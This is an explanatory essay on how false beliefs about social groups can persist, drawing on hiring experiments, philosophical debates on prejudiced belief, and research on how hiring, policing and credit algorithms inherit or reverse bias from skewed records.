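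If every group actually helps 90% of the time, the first group the algorithm tries will probably help, and the estimate for that group will rise above the others. The other estimates stay near 1/2 because the algorithm seldom tries those groups. In 50 simulations of 40 rounds each, the algorithm concentrated on one group and underrated the rest. This result depends on the low starting estimate. An algorithm that started with an estimate of 95% for every group would try another group as soon as the first one failed to help, and it wouldn't underrate a group it had never tried.

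People played a game set in a fictional place called Toma City, where they chose helpers from four invented groups and earned one cent for each success. The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions, and its main comparison involved 100 people for whom all four groups had a 90% success rate. Those who chose their own helpers picked their favourite group about 22 times in 40 rounds and their least favourite about five times. They estimated the groups' success rates, from highest to lowest, at 86%, 67%, 57% and 42%, while people who met ten members of each group at random estimated 93%, 88%, 83% and 76%.

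When the groups really differed, with success rates from 10% to 90%, people who chose for themselves found the best group and judged most of the groups more accurately. The mistake is therefore most likely when the neglected groups are no better than the favourite, so the chooser loses nothing by making it.

The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, tested whether the act of choosing or the resulting sample of experiences caused the differences. Some participants only watched a replay of another person's game. Others saw the same choices with the successes and failures in a different order. All four groups again had a true rate of 90%, and these were the average estimates, in per cent:

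| Participants | Top group | Second | Third | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Watched another person's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Watched the choices with results reordered | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Met people at random | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Ranking the groups creates some spread by itself, as the bottom row shows, so the useful comparison is between rows. People who watched a replay saw slightly larger differences between the groups than people who had made the choices. The lopsided sample was therefore enough to produce the false differences, even when participants had no choices of their own to defend.

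The effect was much smaller in the second experiment. Bai and colleagues measured how far apart each participant's four estimates were, using the standard deviation. Choosing one's own helpers, rather than meeting them at random, raised the standard deviation by 11 points in the first experiment and by 4 points in the second, which compared ten times as many people.

It is also unclear how firmly participants held these beliefs. Someone who has hardly met the Wekis and has to give a number may say 50 to mean "I don't know". In the first experiment, however, people who chose their own helpers also rated the groups as more different in warmth and competence than people who met helpers at random did, which suggests they were not just unsure of a percentage. Participants also knew only each helper's group when choosing, whereas an employer usually has at least an application to read.

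### Sorting groups into different jobs

Stereotypes usually mix good and bad traits. People may think one group is capable but cold and another is warm but incompetent. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2024), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske asked whether the same process could produce this pattern when people were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

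One version of Thompson sampling learns how each group's success depends on a job's status and the trust it requires. If a member of one group, the Rekus, does well as a custodian, the algorithm predicts that Rekus will also do well as dishwashers, because the jobs are similar. It is then less likely to try other groups as dishwashers, or Rekus as doctors. Small chance differences in early results can therefore lead the algorithm to give each group a different type of work.

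In the experiment, 1,310 people either recommended members of the four Toma groups for 20 real occupations or watched the mayor of Toma City make random recommendations. Every group had the same high chance of success in every occupation. People who made their own recommendations spread them less evenly across the groups and afterwards rated the groups as differing more in trustworthiness and competence. One participant mostly sent Aimas to high-status jobs that required trust, Tufas to high-status jobs that required less trust, Wekis to low-status jobs that required trust, and Rekus to jobs low in both. This participant then described the Tufas as competent but not warm and the Wekis as warm but incompetent. Bai and colleagues stress that other participants showed weaker patterns, and that the study tested the model's general predictions, not whether it could reproduce each person's choices.

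Another experiment tested whether people would form weaker stereotypes if they had less to lose by trying an unfamiliar group. In it, 807 new participants played the original game or one of three variants. The first variant paid a bonus for recommending a wider range of groups, the second lowered every group's success rate, and the third made two groups unavailable most of the time. All three variants led people to spread their recommendations more evenly and to rate the groups as more alike.

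The bonus result matches what Lepage found with a similar payment. The lower success rate had the largest effect on ratings, about twice as large as the difference between choosing and watching in the main experiment. More exploration probably doesn't explain all of this effect, because when every group fails often, people have less reason to rate any of them highly, which brings the ratings closer together.

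### Measured beliefs and inferred beliefs

Lepage measured employers' beliefs most directly, by recording them before any hiring and after each B hire and paying employers for accuracy. Bai and colleagues asked about beliefs only after the game, but they had invented the groups and given them equal success rates, so most of the differences people reported must have come from the game itself. Neither experiment involved managers choosing their own staff. Benson and Lepage studied real managers making decisions that mattered to them, but had to infer the managers' beliefs from their hiring.

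A bad experience might change a manager's feelings about a group rather than the manager's estimate of its performance. In experiments in Uganda and the United States, Till Wicker studied what he calls retaliatory discrimination, in which people who feel unfairly treated by members of a group become more likely to discriminate against that group. A manager whose new employee leaves after three weeks might react similarly. Benson and Lepage accept that experience may change tastes, and they count such changes as part of the effect they measure.

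Some of their results suggest learning, especially the stronger reactions of new managers, but others fit that explanation less well. Managers did not respond to the experiences of other managers in the same store, although someone trying to estimate a group's average should find a colleague's hires informative. They may not have known how those hires turned out, or may not have trusted the comparison. Managers also responded mainly to bad experiences from the previous three months, but under the updating formula, an estimate doesn't recover just because time has passed. The effect may have faded because managers forgot, or because their annoyance wore off.

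Attitudes can also affect how people use information. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) describes an experiment in which employers with different implicit biases responded differently to information about the productivity of black and white workers.

Lepage's experiment suggests that employers' hiring choices can be a poor guide to their beliefs. Lepage combined employers' answers to six questions about their attitudes to African Americans into an index of prejudice. Employers who scored one point higher hired about 1.5 fewer workers from group B, even though Lepage had called the groups only A and B. Yet their final beliefs about group B were about as accurate as everyone else's. A researcher who saw only their hiring records might have concluded that they underestimated the group.

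## Whether people who keep such beliefs reason badly

Employers in Lepage's model update correctly on everything they see and still end up with lasting low opinions of group B. So a manager who gives up on the group after one bad hire and thinks poorly of it twenty years later can look closed-minded even if he has updated correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether people who keep false beliefs about groups must be reasoning badly. Economists have described several errors that would make such beliefs last longer.

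### Why there may be no mistake

On the subjective Bayesian view, a rational person's beliefs must obey the laws of probability, and the person must update them correctly on new data. Neither requirement determines what a manager should expect of group B before seeing data. If the group's true average is 68, a manager who initially expects 65 and another who initially expects 72 can both be rational. Objective Bayesians add rules about initial beliefs, such as that someone with no relevant information should treat the two groups alike. But most managers have heard something about both groups long before they hire anyone.

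Failing to collect evidence isn't necessarily a mistake either. An ideal reasoner never expects to decide worse after looking at free evidence, so a manager who refused to read a free, trustworthy report on group B would need to justify that choice. But a trial hire isn't free, and a manager with a low enough estimate of group B and few positions to fill can expect to do better without one. This calculation leaves out what the rejected applicants lose. Someone who thinks that loss should count can object to the manager's priorities without faulting the reasoning.

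### Solomon at university

The philosopher Endre Begby argues in *The Epistemology of Prejudice* that a prejudiced belief can also rationally survive evidence that seems to refute it. He takes an example from Nomy Arpaly that Miranda Fricker also discusses. Solomon grows up in a small, isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. No woman he knows has shown any aptitude for it, and the people around him share his belief. Arpaly and Fricker don't blame him yet. He then goes to university and meets women who are very good at abstract thinking. Arpaly and Fricker say that if he keeps his belief after that, he is at fault for ignoring the evidence.

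Begby replies that a few clever women would refute Solomon only if he believed that no woman could think abstractly. Stereotypes are usually looser generalizations, like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although only female ducks do. Solomon's belief is about averages, so he can accept that some women are cleverer than most men. His university also selected its students for abstract thinking, so he would expect to meet clever women there even if he were right about the average.

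Solomon learns little about women in general from the women he meets at the university. Suppose, for example, that everyone takes a reasoning test on which men average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the university admits anyone who scores above 120. If women's scores have the same distribution as men's, the women he meets will average about 127. If women average 90, the women he meets will still average nearly 126, and he could hardly notice the difference in conversation.

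Solomon could learn much more by counting the women at the university. If men and women have equal averages, as many women as men will qualify, but if women average 90, only one woman will qualify for every four men. A university where half the students are women would be strong evidence against his belief. One where a fifth are women would fit his belief, but it would also fit equal ability combined with a school system that gives far fewer girls the chance to apply. Begby's argument works for Solomon's impressions of individual women, but not for everything he could observe at the university.

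Begby grants some force to the objection that Solomon should look for better evidence, but points out that almost everyone fails in the same way. Many people think that used-car salesmen are dishonest, and few have checked. Blaming Solomon but not them would mean blaming him because his stereotype is false, when his reasoning is no worse than theirs.

Begby extended the argument in a 2021 book, *Prejudice*. In a review, McKenna describes the book's account of "evidential preemption", in which a person passes on a prejudice together with a warning that other people will deny it. A child who has good reason to trust the speaker about the prejudice usually has good reason to trust the warning too, so later denials give the child little reason to change their mind. McKenna objects that Begby shows how prejudiced beliefs could be justified, not that many actual ones are. Some theories also hold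 that a belief is justified only if the person's way of forming beliefs tends to lead to the truth. On those theories, Solomon's upbringing explains his belief but doesn't justify it.

### Asking how the sample arose

Begby also gives the example of Johnny, a boy who hears adults say that girls are worse at maths and sees that the best students in his class are boys. Begby thinks Johnny is rationally required to count his classmates as evidence, if only as weak evidence. Jorgensen (2023), in another review of *Prejudice*, accepts that a rational person could end up prejudiced, but denies that rationality requires Johnny to move towards prejudice. People have limited attention and often misjudge what weak evidence supports, so they may do better to ignore it.

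Jorgensen imagines an event where people toss coins, buttered bread, beanbags and horseshoes, each with a fancy side and a plain side. The next object is a green coin. Eight of the nine green objects so far landed plain side up, but seven of the ten coins landed fancy side up. A spectator's prediction depends on whether they group the objects by colour or by type, and they can't tell from the tosses alone which grouping matters. Similarly, Johnny could sort his classmates by sex, by age or by who has a tutor. Until he has some reason to think that sex is the grouping that predicts ability, he can disregard such a small sample. But the adults' remarks may give him a reason, so this reply is stronger against Begby's claim about the classroom than against his claim about testimony.

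Even accurate statistics can mislead someone who doesn't ask what produced them. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which is whether people can legitimately extend it to new cases. Hear This Idea's interview write-up, *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, gives the example of someone who reads that most Dalmatians are infertile and tells a friend not to bother having hers spayed. The statistic is accurate, but the dogs are infertile because their owners had them spayed.

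The employers in Coate and Loury's model could make the same mistake. They are right that only 40% of group B have trained, but they would be wrong to expect that figure to stay at 40% if group B faced the same promotion standard as group A.

Munton's point also counts against Solomon's position. At university, Solomon asks how the sample arose and concludes that the women there are unusual. He doesn't seem to have asked the same question at home, where women may have had little schooling and few chances to show a talent for abstract thought. Someone who examines only unwelcome evidence this closely is reasoning badly, even if each objection is sound. But this criticism has limits, because a person in an isolated village may have no way of knowing how it differs from other places. Munton also accepts that a faultless process can produce biased beliefs from skewed information.

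### Whether beliefs about people need stronger evidence

*Moral encroachment* is the view that the evidence a person needs for a belief depends partly on what is morally at stake. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, describes a club with about 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. Agnes, a member, sees a well-dressed black man near the coat check and concludes that he works there. Since 50 of the 55 black people at the club are staff, the chance that she is right is 91%. Most people would believe that it will rain if the chance of rain were 90%.

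Basu argues that Agnes's belief is nevertheless unjustified. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for a diner who dislikes nuts, but not for one with a deadly allergy. Basu thinks that people can wrong others just by what they believe about them, so Agnes likewise needs stronger evidence than she would for a belief about the weather.

Georgi Gardiner rejects this view. According to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), Gardiner holds that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical errors, not because they are immoral. Begby objects that strong enough evidence could meet even a very high standard, and the resulting belief might still wrong someone.

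Moral encroachment has limited bearing on disparate beliefs. Agnes has her figures right, whereas the beliefs that matter most here exaggerate a difference. Jorgensen also notes that many defenders of the view apply it to outright belief, not to degrees of confidence. A manager who expects 65 from group B and 75 from group A could satisfy Basu by refusing to conclude that a particular B applicant is weak, yet still reject that applicant because of the lower estimate.

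In *Prejudiced Belief* (Cardiff University, 2021), Begby answers the moral worry differently, by separating blame from the duty to put things right. An employer who could not have known better may not deserve blame but may still owe compensation to the people they turned away. Those people would not have to prove that the employer reasoned badly.

### Ignoring how other people's experiences ended

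*Selection neglect* means treating a selected sample as if it were a random one. The economists Benjamin Enke, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa have studied it in laboratory experiments. Selection neglect can lead managers to share a low opinion of a group because a few of them had bad luck.

Suppose half of all hires from group B turn out well, and four managers each hire one person from the group. Two are disappointed and never hire from the group again. The other two are pleased and each hire a second person from it; one of these hires turns out well and the other badly. A new manager asks all four how often their B hires worked out and hears 0%, 0%, 100% and 50%, an average of 37.5%. But three of the six hires, or half, turned out well. The new manager's average is too low because it gives every manager's record equal weight, even though two of them stopped after one unlucky hire.

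Selection neglect can weaken prejudice as well as support it. If Solomon ignored the university's admissions policy, he would assume its female students were typical of women and give up his belief. The direction of the error depends on which members of a group people see or hear about.

### Counting a belief twice

Solomon uses his beliefs to judge how much the women at university can tell him about women in general, which is legitimate. Someone with *confirmation bias* also lets a belief change what the evidence seems to be. Ruzzier and Woo (2023), in *Discrimination with inaccurate beliefs and confirmation bias*, model employers who learn about a worker in this way, using a method from earlier work by Roland Fryer and colleagues. The employers first interpret each year's output in light of their existing estimate of the worker, which pulls the interpretation towards that estimate. They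 then treat this interpretation as fresh evidence and combine it with the same estimate.

Suppose a worker's true output averages 75, but employers expect 65 because of the worker's group. Their initial uncertainty and the yearly variation in output both have a standard deviation of 10. If the worker produces 75 in the first year, an ideal reasoner's estimate rises to 70. Biased employers read the 75 as 70, and their estimate rises only to 68.3.

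More years of data would eventually correct the ideal reasoner, but not these employers. On average, their estimate approaches

long-run estimate = [h₁ / (h₁ + h<sub>ε</sub>)] × initial estimate + [h<sub>ε</sub> / (h₁ + h<sub>ε</sub>)] × true productivity

where h₁ is the precision of the initial belief, h<sub>ε</sub> is the precision of one year's output, and precision means one divided by the variance. Here the two precisions are equal, so the estimate settles at 70. If employers had expected 75 from an equally productive worker in another group, the two workers' expected pay would differ by 5 for the rest of their careers. The employers' confidence roughly doubles every year because each result seems to agree with them, so the first year's output ends up counting as much as all later years combined.

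An older model by Rabin and Schrag has a similar result. In it, people sometimes misread evidence against their view as evidence for it, and they can end up almost certain of something false even with unlimited data. Confirmation bias is an assumption in both models, and Ruzzier and Woo acknowledge that systematic evidence of it in workplaces is still scarce.

### Judging a person by contrast with another group

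Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, found that people can misperceive an individual because they compare that person's group with another one. They call this error representative signal distortion, and called it contrast-biased evaluation in a 2022 draft.

The 241 participants in their experiment guessed the values of fictitious people from a green group and an orange group. Values averaged 40 in the green group and 60 in the orange group, and participants could see both distributions throughout. In the main version, they learned a person's group and then saw a grid for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots in the grid equalled the person's value. They learned the true number after each of their 75 guesses.

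In the second half of the experiment, after 37 rounds of feedback, participants still perceived about two dots too few for green people and two too many for orange people. These errors were in addition to any reasonable adjustment towards the group average. They disappeared among participants who saw only one group and didn't know about the other, and mostly disappeared with practice among those who saw the dots before learning the group. The contrast between the groups seems to have affected how participants saw the dots, not how they remembered the dots or the groups.

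Participants also made an error in the opposite direction. They gave the group average a weight of less than 20%, when an ideal reasoner with equally blurry impressions would have given it about 44%. The two errors partly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the size of the gap between groups might have missed them. Esponda and colleagues estimate that participants' guesses for a green and an orange person with the same value differed by about 7 points, compared with about 9 for the ideal reasoner. Without the contrast error, participants' gap would have been half as large, and their guesses no less accurate.

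These participants knew the true group averages, so the experiment doesn't show that contrast creates or preserves false beliefs about groups. Contrast could do so where managers rely on their own impressions. If a manager sees every B hire as two points worse than they are, the manager's estimate for the group will end up two points too low, regardless of how many Bs are hired.

### Overconfidence and blame

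False beliefs about a group can also come from a mistake about oneself. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) models a person whose success depends on merit, luck and discrimination for or against their group. The person is certain that they deserve more than they do, but starts with an open mind about everything else and updates correctly.

Such a person keeps doing worse than expected. They put some of this down to bad luck and some to discrimination that favours other people. But if another group benefits from favouritism, its members must deserve less than their success suggests, and members of the person's own group must deserve more. With two groups of equal size, and discrimination that takes from one what it gives to the other, the person eventually overrates their own group by

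c × v<sub>d</sub> / (v<sub>r</sub> + v<sub>d</sub>)

and underrates the other group by the same amount. Here c is how much the person overrates themselves, v<sub>r</sub> is the variance due to luck in their own success, and v<sub>d</sub> is the variance of the noise in their information about discrimination.

If the person overrates themselves by 10 points and the two variances are equal, they overrate their own group by 5 points and underrate the other by 5. They therefore see a 10-point difference between two equally deserving groups, and an equally overconfident member of the other group sees the reverse. Better information about discrimination reduces this imagined difference, which shrinks to 4 points if v<sub>d</sub> is cut to a quarter. Cutting v<sub>r</sub> by the same proportion instead widens it to 16 points, because bad luck becomes a less believable explanation. More data on the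 other group's success changes nothing, since the person can attribute any amount of success to favouritism.

When there are more than two groups, correcting a belief about one group can make beliefs about others less accurate. Someone who learns that one group receives no special favours needs another explanation for their own disappointments, and may think less of an unrelated group as a result.

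The person in this model has a dogmatic prior about themselves, not about the group they come to underrate. The model fits the common survey finding that members of a group see more discrimination against it than outsiders do. It doesn't fit a study that Heidhues and colleagues cite, in which male and female referees were about equally biased in favour of male authors.

### What representative data would do

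One way to tell whether a belief survives through missing evidence or through faulty reasoning is to supply the missing evidence. Suppose a manager expects 65 from group B, with a standard deviation of 5, when the true average is 68 and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10. A researcher shows the manager ratings for 400 randomly chosen B workers, which average 68. The models imply these results:

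| Manager | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 68.0 |
| Ignores how samples arise | 68.0 |
| Has confirmation bias, sees the ratings one at a time | about 65.6 |
| Has confirmation bias, sees only the average | 67.9 |
| Is completely certain of 65 | 65.0 |

The test can't detect selection neglect, because treating a sample as random causes no error when it is random. It detects confirmation bias only if the ratings arrive gradually, because a single average based on 400 people is so precise that the manager has little room to reinterpret it. An overconfident manager of the kind Heidhues and colleagues describe might accept the ratings but decide that whoever gave them favoured group B.

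A manager who doesn't change their mind hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. The manager in the last row is following the updating rule, and so is one who grew up hearing that such figures are fabricated. Researchers would also have to ask what the manager thinks of the data, and even distrusting it can be reasonable if the source contradicts much other apparent evidence.

Lepage's hiring experiment came close to this test. Most of the damage a bad hire did to employers' beliefs disappeared when they had to keep hiring from group B, so most of it came from missing evidence. Participants in the dot experiment saw the correct answer after every guess, so they had no missing evidence, but they kept making the same mistake.

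## How gaps from biased training data differ

So far, the software has mostly learned from fair records, and the mistake has been in a person's beliefs. Real records also have faults. Software trained on the files of prejudiced managers sometimes reproduces their prejudice, as many people expect, but some faults have the opposite effect and lead the software to favour the group that the managers underrated.

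### Three faults in the records

One fault is label bias, where the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the one that matters. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) gives the example of a survey that records whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes, not whether the person has it. The paper assumes that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis. Suppose 10% of both insured and uninsured people have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of the insured cases and only 60% of the uninsured ones. A model trained on diagnoses will put the risk at 9% for insured people and 6% for uninsured people. A larger survey would bring the model's estimates closer to those two figures, not to the true rate of 10%.

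Mikhaeil and colleagues propose using a measurement model, which adds an explicit assumption about how the true outcome produces the recorded one. If doctors find 60% of cases among uninsured people and the survey records a rate of 6%, dividing 6% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 10%. But the 60% has to come from outside the survey, and wrongly estimating it at 75% would give a rate of 8%. Mikhaeil and colleagues also discuss a simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues in which extra information makes label bias worse. Heavy policing leads to more arrests for the same behaviour, so a model that includes the level of policing can predict arrests better but crime worse.

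A firm may also train its software to predict a human decision, such as whom its managers would hire. These decisions are easy to record and exist for every applicant, but the model learns how managers choose, including any gap between groups in their choices.

With selective labels, the recorded outcomes can be perfectly accurate, but they exist only for people a decision-maker accepted. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) distinguishes this problem from label bias, which it illustrates with a school system where one group gets higher grades than another with equal potential.

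### One manager, three models

Suppose applicants with a certain file average 50 points for performance in both groups. The manager also notices a trait that the firm doesn't record, such as how clearly applicants explain their past work. The trait adds 10 points to performance for a third of each group, subtracts 10 for another third, and makes no difference for the rest. The manager judges the trait correctly, but hires As who are expected to reach at least 50 and Bs only if they are expected to reach at least 60.

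The manager therefore hires two thirds of the As, who average 55, and one third of the Bs, who average 60. The firm could use these records to train three different models:

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B, if the bar were 50 | Group B, with the bar at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, using past hires only | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Whether the manager would hire | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as zero | 36.7 | 36.7 | 20 |

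The model in the top row rates Bs 5 points above As. It would have rated the groups equally if the manager had been fair. The other two models rate Bs below As, in line with the manager's choices.

The top model overrates As by 5 points and Bs by 10, so it is not a good model. If the firm hired using only this model's scores and a cutoff of 57, it would hire every B and no As, even though the groups are equal.

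### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this pattern is general, and call it *bias reversal*. Write a person's expected performance as μ + U, where μ is the average for people with the same file and group, and U is the effect of whatever the manager sees and the records omit. The manager hires anyone for whom μ + U is at least c + τ, where c is the ordinary bar and τ is the extra demanded of group B. A model trained on past hires from group B will predict

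μ + E[U | U ≥ c + τ − μ]

As τ rises, only people with higher values of U get in, so their average U cannot fall, and neither can the prediction for group B. This is the hiring version of their Theorem 1. Theorems 2 and 3 cover the other two models. A higher τ lowers the chance that a B applicant gets the job, and lowers average performance when every rejected applicant counts as zero.

Some medical work commonly counts missing outcomes as zero, so an untested patient counts as healthy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites research in which unequal testing produced systematically biased training labels.

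Rambachan and Roth present the theorems for police searches, where prejudice creates more records instead of fewer. Officers who are biased against black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so a smaller share of those searches finds contraband. A model trained on search results will give black pedestrians lower risk scores than it would have if the officers had been fair.

They illustrated this with records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as information hidden from the software. They then deleted some of the searches, as if officers had never made them, to create data sets with different amounts of bias. Half of the people in each data set counted as searched, and the black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. As the bias grew, the model trained on search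 results put fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, put more of them there.

The simulation shows the mechanism working with realistic information about people and places. But it started from searches that officers chose to make, so it can't show what they would have found on the people they let go without searching. The theorem only compares a more biased history with a less biased one, so it doesn't imply that the software will treat the groups equally or favour the group that suffered the bias.

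### A low belief in place of a high bar

Rambachan and Roth describe the manager as a taste-based discriminator, but they note that the extra demand may also come from costs or misperceptions. Suppose the manager uses a bar of 50 for everyone but believes that group B averages 40. The manager will expect 30, 40 or 50 from a B applicant, depending on the trait, and hire only B applicants with the good trait. The firm's records will be the same as they were under the manager with the higher bar, so a belief 10 points too low also leads the software to overrate the group.

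However, only the manager with the low belief has a reason to think better of group B after hiring. That manager expects 50 from each B hire and gets 60, while the manager with the higher bar expects 60 and gets 60.

This correction fails if the belief is too low. A manager who thinks that group B averages 39 expects at most 49 from any B and hires none, so the evidence that would correct the belief never appears, as with the low beliefs described earlier. The software has no B outcomes to learn from either. Theorem 1 applies only where the manager accepts at least some members of the group.

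The two errors can combine oddly if the manager with the low belief uses the new software, which reports 55 for As and 60 for Bs. A manager who takes these scores as averages for all applicants, and then adjusts for the trait, will hire two thirds of the As and every B. One who remembers that past hires had unusually good traits would discount the scores and could work out that both groups average 50.

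### Where the reversal fails

The reversal happens only if managers act on something the records omit. If managers saw only the file, they would treat everyone with the same file and group alike. A higher bar for group B would then mean that no one from B was hired with some files, but the average for B hires with any other file would be correct.

The software also needs accurate records of outcomes. If supervisors mark every B down by 10 points, the recorded average for B hires falls from 60 to 50, and the software rates Bs below As.

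The reversal still occurs when the manager makes random errors, as long as the errors are unrelated to the applicant's real qualities and their distribution meets a technical condition. Errors that are larger for one group may give a different result. Suppose the manager can judge the trait only in As. Every B then looks like a 50, so a manager with a bar of 50 hires all the Bs, and they average 50. The hired As still average 55. The software will rate Bs 5 points lower, although the manager used the same bar for both groups and had no mistaken belief about either.

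A model that leaves out group membership gives everyone with the file the same score, the average for past hires, which is 56.7 when each group has the same number of applicants. Any difference in treatment then comes from the manager, as with the group-blind predictions discussed earlier. The reversal returns if other details in the file reveal the group, and the gap in scores can move in either direction if they reveal it only partly.

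*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) found that a common fairness adjustment can reproduce the old bias. A lender may set separate cutoffs so that equal shares of creditworthy people in each group get loans. With selective labels, the lender can check this only among past borrowers. Suppose creditworthy applicants in both groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the lender used to approve people in group A who scored above 20 and people in group B who scored above 60. To approve 75% of creditworthy past borrowers in each group, the lender would now set cutoffs of 40 for group A and 70 for group B. These cutoffs approve 60% of all creditworthy applicants in group A but only 30% in group B.

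Kallus and Zhou's finding doesn't contradict Rambachan and Roth's, although both used the stop-and-frisk data and their conclusions sound opposed. In Kallus and Zhou's loan example, past lenders decided only on information in the records, so the scores are right. The error arises when the lender sets the cutoffs using an unrepresentative sample. If representative data are available, Kallus and Zhou suggest giving more weight to the kinds of people the old policy left out.

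A firm may also have a financial reason to prefer the biased model. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits from two models for screening applicants from a disadvantaged group. The first predicts whether an applicant is qualified, and the second predicts whether the previous manager would have accepted them. If the manager accepted everyone, the first model learned from a fair sample and the second is useless. If the manager accepted almost nobody, the first model learned only from exceptional people and overrates the rest, while the second rejects nearly everyone and at least avoids bad hires. Jin proves that the two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. Above that level, the model that copies the manager's decisions earns more, so firms have the strongest reason to keep following past decisions when those decisions were most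 prejudiced.

### Police patrols and the records they create

Software can keep a bias going without help from a prejudiced person if its decisions determine what it learns next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, a city has one police officer and two areas, each represented by a colour. Every day, someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

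If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols in each settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn starts with those numbers, the first area's share of patrols will almost certainly settle between 57% and 66%, even if it has no more crime than the other. The starting counts act like a prior that new evidence does not correct.

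If the crime rates differ slightly, say 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with 11%, but this can take a very long time. If both areas start with equal counts, the 10% area's count would have to grow to more than three billion times its starting value before the 11% area got 90% of the patrols. The process is much faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records. In a simulation with Oakland crime rates, where each record had a 1% chance of being discarded every day, the system moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area within 1,000 days, although that area's correct share was 56.7%.

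The urn counts the total crimes found in each area, not the crimes found per visit. A day without a patrol is therefore treated as a day without crime, which is the mistake described in Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 3. Ensign and colleagues correct it by discarding a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled areas. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, the city drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. The remaining records are then in proportion to the true crime rates.

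Residents' crime reports don't depend on patrols, so including them limits the feedback loop. If the Oakland system gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula implies that the busier area would get about 60% of patrols, not far above the correct share. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate. If they don't, the records also have label bias, and the correction may not work.

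In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared PredPol, a commercial system that gives recent crimes more weight, with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes cluster. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol found the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and distributed patrols most equally between black and white neighbourhoods in five. They conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. However, the racial gap in patrols grew fastest under a short-memory version of hot spots policing in five of the eight scenarios.

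In some scenarios the loop led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods. This fits the urn model, where the direction of the bias depends on the existing records and crime rates. Results from Oakland therefore may not hold in another city.

### Accurate scores that miss more people in one group

A gap can also arise when the records are sound, nobody has a mistaken belief and the scores ignore group. Lazar Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, considers a lender who predicts repayment from applicants' finances. If the finances account for the whole average difference between the groups, the expected score of a person with true ability a is

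(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the scores capture. Suppose the groups average 60 and 50, and γ is one half. Two people with a true ability of 70 will then score 65 and 60 on average. The formula resembles Aigner and Cain's, but here nobody adjusts for group. The scores are pulled towards the average for people with similar finances, and those finances already differ between the groups.

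The effect is largest when lenders are selective. In one of Lazar Reich's illustrations, the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation and the scores capture half of the variation in ability. If the lender's cutoff is one standard deviation above the higher-scoring group's average, about 29% of creditworthy applicants in that group get a loan, compared with 9% in the lower-scoring group. If the scores captured 80% of the variation in ability in the lower-scoring group, about 23% of its creditworthy applicants would get a loan.

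Lazar Reich proves that creditworthy people in the lower group can have an equal chance of being accepted only if the lender accepts more people from that group than its share of creditworthy applicants, or if the predictions are more accurate for that group. The lender can accept more people by lowering the group's cutoff, which is a form of affirmative action. It can make the predictions more accurate by collecting more data about the group's members, which Lazar Reich calls "affirmative information".

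To compare affirmative action with collecting more information, Lazar Reich used a US census survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. About 93% of people with some education beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of the rest. At every cutoff, scores based only on assets, debt and income missed a larger share of the reliable payers in the less-educated group. Using many more survey answers for that group reduced the average squared error of its scores from 0.098 to 0.092. With the extra information, a larger share of loans would have been repaid at every cutoff than under affirmative action. Once lenders adjusted their cutoffs to protect their profits, the extra information also usually helped reliable payers in the less-educated group more than affirmative action did.

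The extra information costs money to collect, and it included sensitive details such as food security and participation in social programmes. It also helps less when lenders accept most applicants, because more precise scores can push some reliable payers below a low cutoff.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that errors in credit scores have about twice the standard deviation for minority consumers as for others, and that this difference explains roughly half of the estimated disparities in access to credit. The difference came mainly from the information in credit reports, not the scoring formulas. People who are refused credit also have less chance to build a repayment record, so the imprecision can persist much as a low belief does.

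### Fairness when some outcomes are missing

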